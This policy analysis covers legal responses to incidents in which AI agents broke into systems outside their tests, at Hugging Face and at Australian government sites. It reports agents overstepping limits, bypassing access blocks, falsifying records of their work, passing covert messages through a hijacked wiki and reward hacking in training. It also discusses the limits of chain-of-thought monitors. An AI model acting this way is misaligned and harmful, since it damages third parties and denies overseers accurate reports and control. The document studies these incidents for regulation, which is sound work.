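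Other developers disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. In early August, Meta also said that its AI had hacked another company, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Because three developers were affected within weeks, one company's carelessness can't fully explain the incidents.

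### Why the case does not fit the usual roles

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people picked the victims and used Claude as a tool, whereas no person chose Hugging Face as a target. The agents were after information about a test, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, so AI could be called the target only in the sense that Hugging Face is an AI company. OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, and it was also one of their victims.

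Many of the duties discussed so far would not have helped. OpenAI could not have caught the attack by checking its customers, because no customer was involved. Better protection against weight theft would have made little difference, since the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. Rules on release apply only when a company offers a model to others. Lawfare notes that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. Such a delay keeps a model from the public but lets the developer keep testing it.

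Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this gap to matter more over time. Developers are likely to be the first to use their own strongest models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards than customers get. If AI speeds up research inside these companies, their internal models could move further ahead of those the public or a regulator has seen.

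Some existing rules apply before a model is released. California has rules on the internal use of models, but it lets each company decide what to promise. The EU Code of Practice has rules on sandboxes, but they are meant to keep model weights from leaking, and these agents did their damage without taking any weights.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

Some people who studied the incident worry most about how the agents behaved after finding a way out. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another stopped because its task did not include harming real systems, but resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". Many agents wrote text acknowledging that Hugging Face was off limits, but most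 of those on the board attacked it anyway.

OpenAI attributes part of this behaviour to training. During one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated in complex ways, for example by searching for hidden files or for the code that would grade them, and the training reinforced this cheating. OpenAI had also trained models to work in teams on shared tasks, which it thinks led to the unauthorised cooperation. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared there might not be another.

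If this is the main problem, developers should have to test whether a model stays within its task, as well as how well it can hack, before using it internally. They should also train it to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. METR also wants independent investigations after serious misbehaviour. Investigators would try to establish whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

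In September 2026, AISI published one measurement of this kind, from a simulation in which an agent could attack systems outside its assignment, though nobody had asked it to. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed an attack on such targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The difference could reflect greater ability, a greater tendency to try, or both. The rates come from a single simulation and do not show how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer with the classifiers on.

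### A failure of containment

Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines saying the models had "gone rogue". They argue that this language shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models did what their operators had asked and found complex paths through a computer system, and nobody had reliably enforced a boundary.

OpenAI's own findings give this argument a good deal of support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in its monitoring and governance. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise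 infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs, but not in this test. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

On this view, the duties should govern how companies run their tests. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) advises developers to settle who may authorise reduced safeguards, how staff test the containment, when they must escalate a warning and what records they keep. OpenAI has since adopted similar rules. It now monitors the chain of thought in every test and reinforcement-learning run where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A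 law could make rules like these the minimum for every frontier developer.

Monitoring may work less well in practice than OpenAI's estimate suggests, because its staff tuned the monitor after they knew what to look for. In cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the researcher Küsters warns that recognising one case afterwards is different from raising the alarm in time, and that nobody has accounted for how rare dangerous runs are. Suppose 100 runs in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless runs. Staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms and 99 real ones. If each alert took half an hour to check, they would soon be tempted to ignore the alerts, or they would stop a great deal of harmless research.

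Woodward and Rogoyski go too far in suggesting that the models merely followed instructions. The task was to exploit a program inside the test, and some agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside it. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski's account is more useful to legislators, because an inspector can check whether a sandbox is isolated, whether the monitor is running and who approved the test, but no inspector can yet certify that a model will stay within its task. The agents' behaviour also affects how strong the containment has to be. A sandbox good enough for ordinary faulty software may not hold hundreds of agents that share what they learn about getting out.

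Testing without safeguards was reasonable, but it removed a layer of protection, so the remaining layers needed to be stronger than usual. OpenAI nevertheless resumed testing on 7 July, before its incident managers understood what the agents had been doing.

### Reporting in the European Union

OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It went public a day after making the connection to Hugging Face, and The Indian Express reported that the company had informed the Commission before then. If that notice counted as a first report, OpenAI was well within the deadline. But the five days run from the company's discovery, so the deadline did not shorten the eight weeks between the first sightings in late May and the alert of 19 July.

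Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason to think this one was reportable is that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the Act's exclusion for research and testing does not cover models on sale. The research model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. The think tank cep sees a possible gap in the law because the model was unreleased, but that is true only of the research model. A developer that tests only unreleased models would have a better case for not reporting an incident.

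The Commission has not closed this gap. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model "might" count as placing it on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if it could not cover a model that breaks out of its test environment by itself. Case-by-case judgement lets officials respond to incidents nobody foresaw, but a company has only days to decide whether it must report an incident.

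The severity of an incident is also hard to judge. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and passed messages through it in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not disclose when. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that this met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report of another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

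Hennis points out that the Code, unlike the Act, mentions "near misses". A signatory has to consider them when it reassesses its risks, but it doesn't have to report them. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in May were arguably a near miss. A short report then might have prompted someone outside the company to ask why testing was continuing.

### Reporting under the American state laws

Only one of the three state laws on frontier AI, California's, was in force in July. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it arguably did not require a report of the intrusion. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident could apply: a model deceiving its developer.

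They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's August findings strengthen the case for deception. The agents researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception probably does not apply.

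The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. This attack fits California's definition of such a risk better than GTG-1002 did, because no person was directing it, but it fell far short of the required scale of harm. The state could argue that 700 cooperating agents make a catastrophe more likely, and OpenAI could reply that these agents were pursuing a test score and injured nobody.

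Arnold and Llerena think a company should not have to answer such questions before deciding whether to report. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in a dangerous field or reveal a security failure, even if no harm resulted. To keep the burden low, a company could send a brief notice first and the details once it had the incident under control. They also worry that companies will test less if testing only gives them more to report, so they want minimum testing requirements as well.

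### Does computer-crime law fit?

A person who broke into 41 of a company's servers could expect prosecution, and the executive order of June 2026 gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI in this way. But no person appears to have intended this break-in.

HSF Kramer analyses the problem under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which is useful here mainly as an illustration because Hugging Face is an American company. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff started the test, but they meant the agents to attack programs inside the test.

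Section 3 covers recklessness and includes "causing an act to be done", which could describe setting an agent to work, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. HSF Kramer reads recklessness here as applying to the damage that a deliberate act might do, so it would not seem to cover someone who did not know that the act would happen at all. A developer that repeated the same test in the same kind of sandbox after July 2026 would find it harder to say that it had not foreseen an escape. That might prove it careless, which is not enough for these offences.

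### Who might be sued

Civil law is easier to apply. An AI agent is not a legal person, so any claim has to be against the people or organisations behind it. A court could ask whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care, whether it broke that duty and whether the breach caused the loss. The alarm of 27 June and the advice not to stop the run would be important evidence. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why.

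A victim might also rely on vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for some of an employee's wrongs even if it didn't know about them. Nobody has established whether the doctrine applies to AI agents. If it did, a victim might not have to prove that the developer was careless.

Lawsuits become more complicated when different companies develop and use the agent. Suppose a retailer sets an agent to compare prices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's database and exposes customers' personal data. Those customers could sue the developer of the model, the retailer that deployed the agent or the supplier that failed to keep it out. Under EU and British data protection law, the supplier would also normally have 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of the breach, whether the intruder was a person or an agent. A hacked company therefore has clearer reporting duties than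 the companies whose agent attacked it.

Hugging Face chose to cooperate with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI, which brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. A hospital or a manufacturer would benefit less from a good relationship with an AI developer and might be quicker to sue.

### Who should pay?

Executives disagreed about this at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in early December 2026, after the break-ins at more than 100 companies that autumn. Steve Cahillane, who runs the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for those who create the models but was unsure who should pay for AI-led attacks. Carol Tomé of the delivery company UPS said she would feel very responsible if something happened to her company's data. She thought accountability should match responsibility and would depend on the situation.

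Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, compared the question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable when someone uses their machines to cause harm. The comparison partly fits cases where a criminal misuses a hosted model, although an AI developer can often watch what its customers do and a computer manufacturer usually can't. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI built the agents, set their task, removed their safeguards and ran them on its own computers.

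In September 2026 US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. Axios reported that the commission began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

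## Australia: from the Medicare portal incident to planned mandatory rules

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations whose systems its agents had entered. In mid-August 2026 it found that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage was slight, but the government learned of the break-in late, and only because OpenAI sent an email. In November the government announced plans to impose compulsory safety and security duties on frontier developers.

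### What the agents reached

On 18 June OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its products. The model had to answer research questions using published statistics, including one about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. It went to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some information, the model bypassed the block.

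OpenAI's account of what happened at four agencies appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

| Agency | What the agents did | What OpenAI says they did not access |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Ran commands, wrote files, and took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Individual patient or client records |
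| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Obtained configuration details, job logs and website metadata through a public mapping tool | Crime records of individuals |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records or identifiable survey responses |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public statistics, and tried but failed to bypass access controls | Individual medical records |

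Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no sign that the agent had accessed personal information. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had used the other three websites as "a member of the public might", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), is less reassuring. In it, the company admits that its models accessed "websites", in the plural, in ways they were not authorised to. The agent queried a health database with an exposed key, which members of the public do not normally do, and OpenAI considers it unclear whether the Victorian information should have been accessible.

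### Twelve weeks without notice

OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by writing to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia took until 15 September to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

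For about the first eight of the twelve weeks, OpenAI did not know what its model had done. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, but a reporting deadline could have removed most of the remaining four weeks.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify victims even with only partial information. The company had also begun monitoring models in real time during training, and the week before, it had reported another incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

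Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of old data for more incidents. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The public has to rely on each company's search of its own records.

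### The Rapid Review

A taskforce led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the incident. On 10 November the government released the taskforce's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It kept the full report secret, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, so most of the evidence behind the recommendations is not public.

The taskforce recommended that the government consider making it compulsory to report "misaligned behaviour" and "agentic cyber incidents" within a fixed time. Misaligned behaviour means that a model does something its developer or user did not intend. An agentic cyber incident would presumably include a break-in by an agent, like the one in June. A duty based on these terms could apply even if nobody suffered serious harm, whereas California's law would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach.

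The government will have to decide how serious the behaviour must be before it must be reported. If developers had to report every minor act during training, such as the small falsifications in the Hugging Face case, officials could easily miss the report of a real intrusion.

The review also recommended exploring protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia's existing "limited use" protections restrict how the authorities can use certain information against whoever volunteered it. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the parliamentary committee wanted to expand these protections but the government did not mention them when it announced the new duties. Without protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, though protection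 that is too broad could let a careless developer escape punishment just by reporting promptly.

### A possible crime of failing to prevent harm

Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the Australian Federal Police did not investigate OpenAI. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but the lack of an investigation does not establish that. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was why OpenAI had avoided charges.

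Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to rule out the defence that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". That defence might work under laws like Britain's, which require a person to know the access is unauthorised. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence as one solution. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

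If such an offence had existed in June, the outcome of a trial would probably have depended on the third element. Prosecutors could have pointed to the missing safeguards and the eight weeks in which OpenAI noticed nothing. OpenAI could have replied that it had set a harmless research task and that the agent had caused little harm.

The proposed wording also names only the company that developed the model. If an Australian retailer gave a hosted agent a reckless task and ignored the agent's warnings, the developer might be prosecuted and not the retailer. The government has so far agreed only to consider the offence, along with criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the planned rules.

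### The duties announced in November

On the day it released the recommendations, the government announced that it would put six duties on frontier developers into a law on national AI standards. The developers would have to:

- maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
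- notify the Australian government of incidents "rapidly"
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute, which advises the government, would provide technical expertise and assess the models. The institute started with A$30 million and no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find the people to do this work and how it would know they were capable.

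In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, ministers said the duties would apply to all frontier companies that "wish to operate in Australia". This could make the law clearer than the EU AI Act about tests on unreleased models. If the Australian duties depend on where the company does business, a developer that sells one model in Australia would also have to control its unreleased experimental models. The reference to every stage of development supports this reading, but no draft law existed in November to confirm it.

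The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which is too vague for a company to tell whether the law would cover it. Piper Alderman asks whether the test will use training computation, capability, revenue or something else. Other open questions include what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it, how much access evaluators will get, and whether directors could be penalised personally. The government has not set a starting date. It has promised to consult, with more details expected by the end of 2026 and a bill in 2027.

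### Why Australia changed its approach

In December 2025 the government dropped an earlier proposal for compulsory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws. It reversed that decision in July 2026 and promised national AI standards, two months before it heard about the Medicare breach. The incident gave ministers a strong argument for including security and disclosure in the legislation, but it did not cause the decision to legislate.

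Albanese called the direct consequences minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. He and Marles were angry about the delay. On this view, a foreign company that tests its agents on the open internet exposes Australians to a risk they did not accept and cannot see, so if it wants to sell to them, it should control the risk and tell them when something goes wrong. Albanese also thinks AI companies will lose community support without what he calls "social licence".

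One objection is that the government should have secured its own website. The portal was an old system, and Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". A criminal might have found the same way in. The government has partly accepted this criticism. It asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform, and Home Affairs ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. But some old systems will still be in use after that date, and agencies will still need someone to tell them about break-ins they have missed.

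### Can Australia enforce the rules?

Australia has no frontier developer of its own, so its power over these companies comes mainly from controlling access to its market. OpenAI has customers there and is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government also hopes that companies will train models in Australia, which it believes would give the authorities more "access and influence". But wanting this investment may make the government hesitate to fine the companies.

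Getting evidence is harder. The ASD can examine a hacked Australian server, but the developer holds the agent's instructions, its reasoning and any alarms it triggered. A company that hides an incident may never be caught. Suppose p is the chance that the government discovers a hidden incident, F is the fine for hiding it, and R is what a company loses by reporting. For a company that considers only money, reporting is cheaper when:

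p × F > R

If the government would discover only one hidden incident in twenty, the fine has to be more than twenty times the cost of reporting. Limited use protections would reduce that cost. Whistleblowers, outside researchers and foreign regulators could raise the chance of discovery. A developer that already has to report serious breaches to the EU within five days could send a similar report to Australia at little extra cost.

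Excluding a developer from the market would punish it without necessarily protecting anyone. Its agents could still reach Australian websites from servers abroad, while Australian defenders would lose access to its models. The law would also have little effect on developers that do no business in Australia or on criminals running open-weight models.

International cooperation would help, and Australia joined more than 20 countries in a statement calling for global AI standards. But according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing*, President Trump used his speech at the same UN meeting to attack calls to slow down AI. Australia therefore can't count on American help to inspect a developer in California.

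Enforcement is most likely to work on companies that are fairly willing to comply. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting because it would set clear expectations. A law would give the regulator a deadline to enforce, where it now has only a company's promise, but would be much less effective against a developer determined to hide its mistakes.

### What regulators already ask of boards and banks

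Australian law already places more definite duties on organisations that might be attacked than on AI developers. Assistant Foreign Minister Matt Thistlethwaite explained in CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* that operators of certain critical infrastructure must report cyber incidents and manage security risks. If an AI agent broke into a power company covered by these laws, the company might have to report the attack while the agent's developer had no equivalent duty in Australia.

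Financial regulators are also putting pressure on boards, according to an iTnews article that promotes a webinar on cyber resilience. In May the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, told the firms it licenses to strengthen their defences urgently. It wants boards to have evidence that basic protections work, and lawyers have warned that directors could be liable if proper controls are missing. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, is concerned about processes that depend on a single overseas AI model. An outage, a cyberattack or a foreign government's decision could stop these processes, as the American export controls did for users of Fable 5 in June.

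In August the ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors advised boards to ask whether they could still respond if attacks took hours rather than days. They also warned that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so postponing small repairs is risky. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises government bodies, critical infrastructure and large companies to give internet-facing services as little access as possible, separate them from the internal network, and approve limited automatic responses in advance. The Medicare portal was a standalone system, which may have helped limit the damage.

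These measures work against both criminals and stray agents, but a bank can't inspect a foreign developer's tests or switch off that developer's agents. Greg Sadler, lead author of a 2025 study of gaps in Australian AI law, argued that regulation should place each risk on whoever can best manage it. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), he said that making businesses responsible for faults inside a model is like telling people to install their own airbags.

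The planned notification duty could also leave private victims without a timely warning, because as announced it would require developers to notify the Australian government but not the organisation their agent had entered. If an agent took passwords from a bank, the bank would need to know immediately so that it could change them. The law would have to require either the developer to warn the bank directly or the government to pass on the warning faster than Services Australia did in September.
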